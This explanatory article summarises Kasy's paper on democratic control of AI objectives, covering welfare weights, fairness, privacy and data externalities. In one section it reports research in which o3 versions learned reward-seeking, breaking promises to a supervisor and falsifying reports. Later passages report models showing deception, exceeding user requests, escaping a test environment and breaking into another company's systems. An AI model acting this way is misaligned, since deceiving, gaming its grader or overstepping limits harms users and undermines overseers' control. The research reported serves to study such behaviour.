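# Maximilian Kasy's working paper on the political economy of AI and democratic control of the means of prediction

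## Where the paper came from and the concepts it uses

*The Political Economy of AI: Towards Democratic Control of the Means of Prediction* is a paper about the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) that the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy first circulated in April 2023. Kasy describes an AI system as maximizing a measurable quantity, such as clicks on advertisements or a firm's profits. This quantity is the system's objective, or reward, and a person or organization has to choose it. Because people's interests in that choice conflict, Kasy argues that the people AI systems affect should make it together. He argues that this requires shared control of the means of prediction, his term for the resources that go into AI, chiefly data and computing power.

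Kasy studied mathematics and statistics and earned his doctorate at Berkeley. *Maximilian Kasy*, his staff profile at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford), lists earlier posts at UCLA and Harvard. He teaches machine learning theory at Oxford, and his research on economic inequality includes trials of basic income and guaranteed jobs. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research center at the City University of New York, he said he had long pursued the two interests separately and that AI brought them together.

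### From a forum reply to a handbook chapter

Kasy's argument began as a reply to Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2021 Acemoglu wrote the lead essay, *Redesigning AI*, for a forum on AI in the magazine Boston Review, and ten individuals or teams wrote responses. Acemoglu held that companies were automating too much work and investing too little in making workers more productive, a position that MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken* summarizes. He thought it was not too late to change course.

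Kasy wrote one of the responses, "The Means of Prediction", with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, his co-author that year on a paper about algorithmic fairness. The editors of Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* summarized its message as being that discussions of fairness do not go far enough and that people need to think harder about who controls data and algorithms. Kasy later told the Stone Center that the phrase alludes to Karl Marx's "means of production". In the later paper, he repeated almost unchanged the reply's argument that because companies exist first of all to make a profit, appeals to the ethics of their managers and engineers will achieve little unless unions, journalists, regulators or other outsiders apply pressure.

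Kasy returned to Acemoglu's work on October 26, 2022, in slides titled *Democratic control of the means of prediction*. He agreed with Acemoglu that technical progress creates winners and losers, that its direction depends on social decisions, and that only democratic control can spread the benefits widely. But they modeled AI differently. Acemoglu treats it as a production technology, which changes how much an economy can make from its workers and capital. In that framework, a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker of the same type would add. A new technology can raise total output while lowering that extra amount. A warehouse with new machines might ship more parcels, but if an additional packer adds less than before, packers' pay falls.

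Kasy proposed to treat AI as automated decision-making instead, in which a system uses recorded data to choose actions that maximize a stream of rewards. He then asked who chooses the reward, who controls the data, and who controls the hardware and software that do the optimizing. A production function can't address the first question, because it describes what a technology can do and leaves out what its owner wants from it. Kasy's model also includes more people than wage equations, which cover only workers. A program that helps to set bail or rank news stories also affects defendants and readers, who need not work for whoever runs it.

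In 2022 Kasy counted data, computational infrastructure and the choice of reward among the means of prediction. By 2023 he treated the objective as what people ought to control, and data and computational infrastructure as the means of controlling it. The later version makes a stronger claim, because it implies that a public with a formal say over objectives but no control over the data and computers would not really control the objectives.

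Kasy's February talk *The political economy of AI* (2023) already contained the paper's four premises in nearly their final wording. He released the full text in several series that April. Oxford's economics department issued it as working paper 1014 on April 14, and it appeared on the SocArXiv repository five days later. The same month it became INET Oxford working paper 2023-06, at 28 pages, and Stone Center working paper 65. In April 2024, the IZA Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn published Kasy's *The Political Economy of AI* (2024) as Discussion Paper 16948.

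Kasy referred to the text as a chapter from the start, and Oxford University Press published it on February 24, 2026, as *The political economy of AI* in *The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law*. Kasy's book on the same theme, *The Means of Prediction* (2025), had come out some months earlier, although the chapter is the older work. The chapter's wording barely changed before publication. The 2024 introduction repeats the 2023 one almost word for word, and the 2026 abstract contains the same four premises. The framework therefore dates from the months around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Kasy's running examples are advertising, hiring, credit and bail rather than chatbots.

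### The four premises

Kasy calls his discussion "opinionated" and sets out what it rests on:

1. AI systems take in data and produce actions that maximize a single, measurable objective.
2. Different people have different objectives, which may conflict. Judged by those objectives, AI systems almost always generate winners and losers.
3. Any verdict on whether AI is good for society as a whole has to combine individual gains and losses, and so has to trade one person's against another's.
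4. Only democratic control of objectives, and of the data and computational infrastructure behind them, can resolve the social issues that AI raises. Democratic control means public debate and binding collective decisions, at many levels of society.

The examples in Kasy's February 2023 slides illustrate the first two premises together. In each, the software may be doing exactly what its owner wants. A social network selects posts to maximize engagement and, ultimately, advertising revenue, and may harm teenagers' mental health. A sales platform sets prices to maximize monopoly profits at its customers' expense. A hiring program picks candidates who will add to profits and will not join a union.

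The fourth premise is really the conclusion, and it does not follow from the other three alone. Someone could accept that AI creates losers and that society must weigh their losses, but still prefer to leave the weighing to courts, expert regulators or market competition. Kasy needs further claims about who has the power and the motive to change what algorithms maximize to rule out those alternatives.

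### Objectives, predictions and decisions

Kasy bases the first premise on a leading textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who define AI as building "rational agents". These are programs that receive information about their surroundings and choose the action that is expected, on the evidence so far, to score highest on a performance measure (the objective). Older "expert systems" drew logical conclusions from knowledge that human experts had written down. Machine learning, now the dominant approach, uses statistical methods to find patterns in data.

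The most common form of machine learning is supervised learning, which means predicting an outcome Y from observable features X. An employer might want to predict how much a job applicant would contribute to the firm (Y) from the applicant's education and work history (X). The program learns a function g from past cases in which both X and Y are known, and g(X) is then its prediction for a new applicant. A loss function l puts a number on how bad each error is. The aim is to make the average prediction loss as small as possible:

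E[l(g(X), Y)]

E stands for the average over cases that the program did not learn from. When Y is a quantity, a typical loss is the squared error, (g(X) − Y)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. When Y is a category, such as "will repay" or "will not repay", a typical loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

Even this simple 0-or-1 loss contains a judgment about what matters, because it counts every mistake equally. If a program predicts which defendants will commit another crime, flagging someone who would not adds the same loss as missing someone who would. Anyone who thinks one of these mistakes is worse than the other needs a different loss function.

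The average has to be taken over new cases because a program can fit its old ones too well. A sufficiently flexible function can reproduce every past hire's record, including what was due to chance, and then predict badly for the next applicant, a problem called overfitting. The usual safeguard is to train the program on one part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. Predictions improve with more past cases, richer features and more flexible functions, and Kasy attributes many of this century's advances to progress in these areas and to better hardware. Data and computing power matter so much to the political half of his argument because whoever has more of them can usually predict better. Deep learning, the most successful branch of supervised learning, builds g from a very large number of simple functions, called neurons, and works best when data are plentiful.

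A prediction does not yet hire or reject anyone. For that the employer needs a rule h that turns features into a decision, W = h(X), where W is 1 for "hire" and 0 for "do not hire". Kasy calls this targeted treatment assignment, with "treatment" borrowed from medicine to cover any decision about a person, such as lending, admitting or detaining. A typical objective is to maximize

E[h(X) · (Y − c)]

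where c is the cost of treating someone, in this case the wage. Applicants whom the firm turns down add zero to the sum, and each one it hires adds the difference between contribution and wage. If the wage is $30,000, an applicant who would contribute $34,000 adds $4,000, and one who would contribute $28,000 subtracts $2,000. The firm cannot know Y in advance, so it puts the prediction in its place and hires everyone for whom g(X) is at least c. In his February 2023 slides Kasy had a simpler version without the cost term, E[h(X) · Y], and a threshold of zero. The two agree if Y is already net of cost, but the version of 2024 has the merit of showing the wage, which is what separates those who get the job from those who do not.

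One practical difficulty is that decisions affect what data are available. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A program that learns from the bank's records may therefore misjudge similar applicants.

Kasy extends the scheme to programs that learn as they act. A multi-armed bandit algorithm handles cases one after another, for example by choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website. It balances trying out options against using the one that has worked best so far, to maximize the average outcome over time. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation the program faces next, as a move in chess changes the board, so the program has to estimate each action's future reward as well as its immediate reward.

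In all of these methods somebody supplies Y, and the mathematics is the same whatever Y measures. In the hiring formula, Y is the applicant's value to the firm, and the formula does not include what the job would be worth to the applicant.

### Judging the result for society

To bring the applicant's side in, Kasy turns to welfare economics. Economists and machine learning researchers share the mathematics of optimization and probability, as he points out in the 2023 slides, but economists are used to having many people in the model, with unequal resources and conflicting interests. Let V₁ be a number for how well the first person is doing, V₂ the same for the second, and so on up to Vₙ. A social welfare function,

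F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

combines these numbers into one judgment of how well society is doing. A technology or a policy is desirable if it raises F. Writing the function down is easy, but anyone who wants to use it first has to settle who counts, how to measure their welfare, and how to trade one person's gain against another's loss.

The list of people might include a country's citizens, everyone who lives there, or all human beings. Kasy also asks about including future generations and animals, but does not decide who belongs on the list. The choice can determine how an AI system is judged, since a company may sell the system in one country and train it with the labor or data of people in another.

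Measuring welfare is harder. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects may lose a lot of income without losing any formal legal rights, the narrowest standard Kasy mentions. Most economists use utility, which ranks a person's options by what that person would choose. Choices can also express the value of a change in money. For example, someone who is indifferent between two apples and three euros values the apples at three euros. But choices alone cannot show whether three euros do more for one person than for another, and it is hard to say anything about inequality without that kind of comparison. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing what people have, in rights, health, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The economist Amartya Sen proposed comparing what people are effectively able to do, given the legal, economic and cultural limits on them.

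The last choice concerns trade-offs. For a small change, the effect on social welfare is

dF = ω₁ · dV₁ + … + ωₙ · dVₙ

where dV₁ is the first person's gain or loss and ω₁ is that person's welfare weight, the amount by which F rises when the person becomes slightly better off. Suppose a pricing algorithm brings a rich shareholder €100 and costs a poor customer €60. With equal weights the sum is +40 and the algorithm is an improvement. If the customer's weight is twice the shareholder's, the sum is 100 − 120 = −20, and it does harm. Some models in law and economics simply add up euros, which amounts to equal weights. Kasy calls this very anti-egalitarian, because an extra euro for a billionaire then counts as much as one for a person who is starving.

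The framework accommodates radical and conservative views, but it is not neutral. Kasy says it excludes the view that the greatness of a nation or its culture matters however much it harms individuals. It also excludes libertarianism, in the sense that any outcome is just if it came about through private property, contracts and voluntary exchange. Such a libertarian would reject the third premise and see no need to add up the losses from an algorithm that broke no contract. People who accept the premise still have to choose the weights, and in the 2023 slides Kasy denies there is any "objective" way to do so.

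## The paper's account of who decides what algorithms maximize

A firm that maximizes E[h(X) · (Y − c)] counts only its own gains. The formula for a change in social welfare, dF = ω₁ · dV₁ + … + ωₙ · dVₙ, includes a term for everyone the firm's decision affects. Kasy's account of power starts from this difference.

In an invented example, the owner of a social network can switch to a new algorithm for choosing which posts people see. X is a user's viewing history, h(X) = 1 means showing a post, and Y − c is the advertising revenue from the post, net of costs. The switch is worth +10 to the owner and −8 to each of two users, who sleep worse because of it. The owner switches because only the +10 enters the owner's formula, but with equal welfare weights the effect on society is 10 − 8 − 8 = −6.

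Other weights can reverse the verdict. If the two users have the same weight, the switch does no harm to social welfare only when

10 · ω(owner) − 16 · ω(user) ≥ 0

which means that the owner's weight has to be at least 1.6 times a user's. Anyone who defends the switch on welfare grounds has to defend that ratio.

Kasy points out that one can also read the weights "in reverse". An observer starts with the policies a society has adopted and works out which weights would justify them, rather than choosing weights and deriving a policy. He suggests treating these weights as a measure of effective social power, meaning whose interests the powerful serve. If a society lets the owner switch, it behaves as though the owner counted for at least 1.6 users. That one decision gives only a lower limit. If the same society blocked a harsher algorithm that would bring the owner 10 and leave each user 30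 worse off, the owner could count for at most 6 users, and more decisions would narrow the range further.

Kasy does not estimate any such weights, and doing so would be difficult because the observer has to know everyone's gains and losses in comparable units. The calculation also assumes that whoever allowed the switch knew about the harm. If legislators did not know that the new feed kept people awake, the 1.6 would partly reflect their ignorance.

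### From data and computers to objectives

Reverse weights describe who has power without explaining how they got it. Kasy's explanation is that those who control data and computational infrastructure choose the objective. He told the Stone Center that the people who control the means of prediction control the algorithms built on them. In the feed example, the owner has the users' click records and the computers to learn from them. Users who would prefer a different algorithm have neither, so they cannot train one. Because the owner's company exists to make a profit, it picks an objective that serves profit. The economist David Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's later book, agrees, writing that the "decision weights" are clearly tilted toward those who control the means of prediction.

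Control of inputs is less closely tied to control of objectives than this account suggests. A bank can rent computing power from a cloud company and still decide what its credit program maximizes. A legislature that owns no computers can forbid the bank to use certain information. Controlling an input gives someone power over the objective mainly when others need the input and cannot get it elsewhere. Whether that is so depends on the market and the law, neither of which the paper examines in detail.

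None of the paper's ten numbered equations represents who controls the inputs or how the parties bargain over them. Four describe what different kinds of algorithms maximize, and three describe individual welfare and how to combine it. The other three show how a decision changes one person's welfare, define a standard of data privacy, and relate a country's output to its workers, capital and technology. One of Kasy's subheadings mentions "threat points", a term from bargaining theory for what each side would be left with if negotiations failed, but he never writes one down. He states his normative framework mathematically but his theory of power only in words. The paper has no data and no equilibrium, meaning a stable outcome that follows from what each party wants and can do, so it cannot predict how far a company would change its objective if, say, its users gained control of half the data.

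Kasy's later policy brief, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), examines in more depth why control is concentrated. It starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. These laws led companies to build enormous data centers, which few can afford.

### Who could change the objective

If companies choose profit, someone else has to give them a reason to choose differently. Kasy looks for "agents of change", people or organizations with the interests, values and capacity to redirect a technology. The question of who these agents are comes from political theory, and he cites the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. He also draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea that when no single group is strong enough, several can form a coalition around a leading one if they come to share interests and a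 sense of identity.

Each of Kasy's candidates can put pressure on a company. Workers and their unions can strike. Journalists and civil society groups can publicize a company's actions and organize consumer boycotts. Governments and courts can use taxes, legislation and litigation. Kasy wants such pressure to bring the most profitable course closer to the one that is best for society. In the feed example, a boycott that cost the owner more than 10 would stop the switch. A tax of 8 for each of the two harmed users would also stop it, and would be more precise because the owner's net gain would become 10 − 16 = −6, the same as society's with equal weights.

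But neither measure puts data or computers under anyone else's control. This is awkward for Kasy's fourth premise, that only democratic control of objectives and inputs can resolve the social issues AI raises. He says minimal rules against the worst harms are not enough, but a tax that covered all the harm would not be minimal. His best answer draws on his remarks elsewhere about measurement, since a government can tax the harm at 8 per user only if it can find out that the harm is 8.

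### Two arguments for democratic control

Kasy's first argument for democratic control is instrumental. People who are bound to pursue profit, or some other narrow interest, will not choose objectives that broadly improve welfare, so the choice should go to people whose interests are closer to society's. Because this argument depends on results, it would favor an expert agency if the agency reliably picked better objectives than the public did.

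The second argument treats self-determination as a goal in itself. Kasy argues that people whose lives are closely entangled cannot determine their own fate through private choices alone, so they need a share in collective ones. He observes that most people in modern societies support elections but accept that the owners of capital make the decisions at work, where people spend much of their waking life. Kasy considers this division between politics and the economy a historical accident and, following Wright, regards democratization as unfinished. By the same reasoning, he wants people to have a say in the objectives of AI systems that goes beyond national elections. On this argument, even a very good expert agency would be insufficient because it would not give people that say.

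The two arguments can support different decisions. Suppose, in another invented case, that an algorithm raises two people's welfare by 1 each and lowers a third person's by 8. A simple majority would vote to adopt it, although with equal weights it lowers social welfare by 6. Unlike a social welfare function, the vote doesn't take into account how much each person gains or loses. Kasy's definition of democratic control includes public debate, which might persuade the two to give up their small gain. He doesn't show that it would, and a community that wanted to protect the third person might need rights or vetoes that limit what a majority can do.

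### Value alignment as a conflict among people

Computer scientists usually describe the problem of AI objectives differently. In 2019, Stuart Russell warned of a failure of "value alignment", in which people give machines objectives that do not quite match their own. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible eventually eliminates human beings because they might switch it off.

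Kasy thinks milder versions of this problem already exist. One of his examples is software that matches unemployed people to jobs. An employment agency may set it to maximize the share of proposed matches that end in employment. If job seekers also face penalties for refusing an offer, the software may do this most easily by proposing jobs for which they are overqualified. They take the jobs, and their skills and wages decline.

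Kasy argues that in many cases the conflict is between those who set an algorithm's objective and the rest of society, a reframing that Autor calls "almost self-evidently correct". When a social network's feed harms teenagers, the algorithm is still serving the company, which regards the harm as collateral damage. Making the algorithm follow the company's wishes more closely would not help the teenagers.

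Kasy's qualification "in many cases" is important. The job-matching agency may want people to find suitable work but have chosen a poor measure of it, in which case better measurement could help without any transfer of power. Better measurement would not help with the social network, because the company can know about the harm and still prefer the revenue.

### Outcomes that nobody measures

A separate argument in the paper would hold even if everyone agreed on what they wanted. It comes from a 1991 model in which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees with more than one task. Suppose a teacher divides her effort between preparing pupils for tests and making them curious, and her school can measure test scores but not curiosity. The larger the bonus the school pays her for test scores, the more effort she will move from curiosity to test preparation. Holmström and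 Milgrom used this to explain why employment contracts seldom tie much pay to measured results.

Kasy applies the same reasoning to algorithms. An optimizing program ignores consequences that its data do not record, and the better it optimizes, the more unrecorded benefits may be lost. Sometimes a substitute measure is available. Medical researchers who cannot wait to see which patients die may use blood pressure instead, but this works only if the substitute is related to the real outcome in certain ways.

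Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by not writing down an objective. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, a program observes what people do and infers the reward that would make their behavior optimal. Inferring welfare weights from a society's choices applies a similar idea to the whole society. If users often give up some entertainment to read reliable news, the program can infer that reliability deserves more weight. But it can adjust the weights only of things that appear in its data, so it can't give loneliness a weight if nothing in the data records it.

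Things nobody measures may still leave traces in behavior. Lonely people, for example, may use a website differently. These traces help only if they are in the data and still mean the same thing once a powerful algorithm begins to influence them. Kasy concludes that better engineering cannot remove the limit and that in many settings people may do best not to use powerful optimizing algorithms at all. The limit applies equally to a citizens' assembly. If the assembly told a social network to maximize a survey score for well-being, the algorithm would neglect whatever the survey left out.

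### Do trained models pursue the objective they were trained on?

The argument so far assumes that a system maximizes the objective its owner chose, but strictly speaking, the training process does the maximizing. It adjusts a model until the model scores well on the training cases, and the finished model may have learned a different rule that also scores well on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite two examples from earlier research. A program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, and a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. Researchers call the first case goal misgeneralization, because the program kept its skills in new situations but used them for the wrong goal.

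Companies train language models by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring their answers. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the possibility that a model learns to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which they call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, no one can tell such a model from one that follows the developers' intentions.

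To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the roles. In the test that followed, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to complete a coding task. If the copies behave very differently, and the difference matches what their documents said the grader rewarded, that indicates reward-seeking.

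They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. With an early version, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. On neutral questions of coding style, the late version also followed the grader more than the early one, though the increase was weaker and less certain on some tasks. These were intermediate versions without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

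The findings support Kasy's emphasis on who sets the measurable objective, because in the late version the grader's supposed preference outweighed what the company's leadership supposedly wanted. But they also show that choosing an objective does not fully determine what a model will do. A model that follows its predictions about a grader may behave differently when no grader is present or when those predictions are wrong. Training can also have effects that nobody chose. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training a model to cheat on its tasks made it misbehave in unrelated situations.

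The first premise fits Kasy's own examples better. A program that places advertisements or grants credit usually predicts an outcome and then picks the option that scores highest on a formula its owner wrote. Even in such programs, the prediction can go wrong outside the training data, as the pneumonia program shows. If the public won control of a large language model's objective, it would still need people to test whether the model pursued that objective.

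### Are companies incapable of choosing welfare?

Kasy's other contestable premise is that actors bound by profit are "structurally incapable" of making technological choices that broadly improve welfare. Taken literally, this is false. If a new feed brought the owner 10 and each user 3, a profit-maximizing owner would adopt it and everyone would gain. Kasy also says that outside pressure can bring profit and welfare closer together. The claim is more plausible when the two conflict and there is no outside pressure.

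Events in 2026 offer some evidence. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August to strengthen its safeguards (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

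A defender of Kasy can explain both decisions by profit. Customers do not want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI was also under pressure after its models escaped a test environment that summer and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of an earlier model. The shelving of Astra therefore cannot show which motive was at work. Højmark's team had the same difficulty with models, and the similar remedy here is to look at cases where the motives would lead to different decisions.

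Anthropic's dispute with the US military comes closer to such a case. The company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions. Refusing the government may still have helped Anthropic attract staff and customers, but the refusal is harder to explain by profit than the Astra decision.

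The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, bears on the premise differently. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Nolan notes that they do not ask any company to slow down now. They cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but one that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

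The letter is evidence against Kasy's low expectations of managers and engineers, since over a thousand of them publicly asked for a way to restrain their own industry. It also supports his view of the structure they work in, because the signers say they have the values but lack the capacity, which is why they turned to a government. Their request might also suit their employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, and a rule that binds every competitor puts each company at less of a disadvantage than acting alone.

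All of these decisions concern dangerous or military uses, and none changed what a social network or a hiring program maximizes, where the harm is gradual and rarely makes the news. The evidence is enough to reject "structurally incapable" as a universal claim, but it gives little reason to expect companies to give up ordinary profitable objectives.

Kasy's argument from self-determination does not need the premise. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for withholding the model but still objected that a private company should not make that decision.

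## What the paper concludes about fairness, privacy, explanation and work

Kasy applies his account of objectives and power to several practical debates about AI. Researchers and lawyers have often proposed remedies that focus on a single algorithm or a single person, such as a statistical test for bias or a property right in one's own data. Kasy objects that these remedies do not change who chooses the objective.

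### Fairness

Researchers have proposed many definitions of a fair algorithm, some of which contradict each other. Most of them compare people from different groups who have the same "merit". Merit means whatever the decision-maker wants to maximize, so in hiring it is Y, the applicant's contribution to profit. Kasy concentrates on a definition called predictive parity. Let A be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of another. A hiring rule satisfies predictive parity if

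E[Y | W = 1, A = 1] − E[Y | W = 1, A = 0] = 0

The two terms are the average merit of the people hired (W = 1) from each group. If the women a firm hires are more productive on average than the men it hires, the firm may have held women to a higher standard.

Suppose ten people from each of two groups apply to a firm. Merit is 1 for those who would do the job well and 0 for the rest, and the firm can predict it perfectly. Nine people in the first group and one in the second have a merit of 1, perhaps because the second group went to worse schools. The firm hires these ten. Average merit among those hired is 1 in both groups, so parity holds, although the firm has hired 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

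*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020 manuscript, later a 2021 conference paper) makes three criticisms of such definitions of fairness. The definitions accept any inequality explained by differences in merit, whatever caused those differences. They consider only how the algorithm treats people, not the advantages people already have. Because they compare groups, they overlook inequality within each group.

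To illustrate the second criticism, Kasy and Abebe imagine an employer who receives a subsidy for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. Half of each group has merit. Members of the advantaged group start with one unit of income and the others with none, and a job adds one unit. With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone in the disadvantaged group and only those with merit in the advantaged group. Everyone ends up with at least one unit, but parity fails because average merit among those hired is 0.5 in the disadvantaged group and 1 in the advantaged group. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only people with merit, so parity holds but a quarter of the population ends up with no income.

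Kasy traces such definitions to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work, which treated discrimination as a departure from the decisions that profit-maximizing firms would make in competitive markets. Kasy says that a profit-maximizing firm is automatically fair whenever merit is perfectly predictable. This claim is too broad, because the proof covers only merit that is either 0 or 1. In another of Kasy and Abebe's examples, an employer sees everyone's merit and hires all those with at least 1. Merit is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in one group, and 1 or 2 in the other. This employer maximizes profit but fails the fairness test, because the average merit of those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second.

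Kasy and Abebe also used data on American defendants whom a program called Compas had scored for their risk of committing another crime. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under three ways of scoring. The first lowered Black defendants' scores and raised white defendants' scores by one point each. The second kept the actual scores, and the third gave the maximum score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the minimum to everyone else.

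| Scoring | Share of high-scoring defendants who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread of the middle half of jail times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 days |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 days |

Predictive parity improves down the table, as the gap in reoffending shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to 0, but inequality in jail time does not. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the races grows at each step, but in their figures it grows only at the first, where the gap in average jail time rises from about 12 days to 23. Perfect prediction hardly changes that gap, though it more than doubles the spread in jail time among defendants as a whole.

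Kasy concludes that unions, civil society groups and policymakers should audit what an algorithm does to people's welfare. If V¹ is a person's welfare with the treatment and V⁰ without it, then

V = W · V¹ + (1 − W) · V⁰

An auditor sees only one of the two values for each person. For instance, the auditor does not know what a rejected applicant would have earned in the job. The auditor therefore has to estimate the missing value with causal inference, the statistical methods for working out what would have happened otherwise. Combining these estimates with the change in who receives the treatment gives the effect of switching from one algorithm to another.

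Such estimates depend on assumptions that may not hold. The Compas results assume that among defendants with the same recorded age, race, sex, criminal history and charge, nothing else affects both the risk score and time in jail, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. Kasy's formula also assumes that treating one person does not affect anyone else, which is false when applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs.

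There is also an objection of principle to welfare audits. If an employer rejects someone out of prejudice and hires another applicant who is just as poor, total welfare may be unchanged, but the rejected person has been wronged. A welfare audit would miss this, while a parity test might catch a pattern of it. The computer scientist Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, agrees with Kasy that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. That is a good reason not to stop at parity tests, but regulators can still use them to look for prejudice.

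### Privacy

Audits and the algorithms they examine both need data about people. Removing names does not make such data anonymous, because even the last few films someone watched may identify them. The leading approach to protecting privacy in computer science is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a database's output.

Let D be a database and D′ the same database with one person's data added or removed. An algorithm M turns a database into a report, such as a set of averages or a trained model, with some randomness mixed in. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible reports,

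P(M(D) ∈ S) / P(M(D′) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε)

With ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so one person's data can raise the probability of any report by at most about 10.5%, for example from 20% to 22.1%. This holds whatever else the reader knows. But the values of ε add up when an organization publishes several reports from the same data. Ten reports at 0.1 guarantee only ε = 1, which means one person's data could multiply the probability of a given set of reports by up to about 2.7.

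Kasy uses this guarantee to argue against relying on individual rights. In his example, a health insurer wants to learn how certain risk factors, which are public, predict a disease, which is private. It offers patients money for their data and promises differential privacy. Each patient can reason that the insurer will learn almost the same thing, and set almost the same premiums, with or without one more record. Selling does the patient almost no harm, so a patient who owns the data will sell. Once enough patients have sold, the insurer knows which risk factors matter and charges more to everyone who has them, including people who refused to sell.

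Economists call this effect on other people a data externality. If the insurer pays €20 for a record and later charges each high-risk customer €300 more, a high-risk customer who sells loses €280, while one who refuses alone loses the full €300. They would all be better off if nobody sold, but none of them gains by refusing alone. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Following the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, Kasy concludes that the people affected by such patterns must decide together what data to collect.

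The example doesn't fit the dilemma neatly, because low-risk customers may pay less once the insurer can tell them apart from the others. If 90 customers out of 100 save €30 each and the other ten pay €300 more, the customers could well vote to approve the data collection. A law against basing premiums on those risk factors would protect the ten better and leave the data available for medical research. Such a law is also a collective decision, but like a tax on harm, it doesn't change who controls the data.

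Kasy also claims that differential privacy reduces the performance of machine learning very little. This is correct for the insurer. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 patients with a risk factor have the disease. A standard method with ε = 0.1 adds random noise to the count, typically about ten patients. That changes the estimated rate of 10% by about 0.01 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the sampling error for a group that size.

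For large language models, the claim has so far been wrong. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a Google model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained with differential privacy from the start. They estimate that it performs like non-private models from about five years earlier. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while a comparable non-private model scored 40%. The gap was 22 percentage points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, but only 3 on a test of social common sense. The guarantee was also much weaker than in the insurance example. Its ε of 2 allows a ratio of 7.4, and it covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a person whose data fill many sequences has less protection.

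Rare facts are especially hard to learn with differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2, an older model, on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε at 13 or below it did not learn them even at 60. In other experiments, private models generated more false statements rather than only leaving out what they had not learned.

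The externality argument still holds in a narrower form. A pattern that recurs across 100,000 patients is detectable despite the noise, and the insurer can apply it to people who never shared anything. A pattern found in only a handful of patients with a rare condition may be lost in the noise, so differential privacy can give small groups some protection that Kasy's argument overlooks. If a company skips differential privacy because of the cost, patients have a personal reason to withhold their data, and property rights would then reduce collection somewhat, though one patient's refusal would still not hide a common pattern.

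### Explanation

People can take part in decisions about data and objectives only if they understand what an algorithm does. Kasy distinguishes explaining a single decision from explaining the rule behind it.

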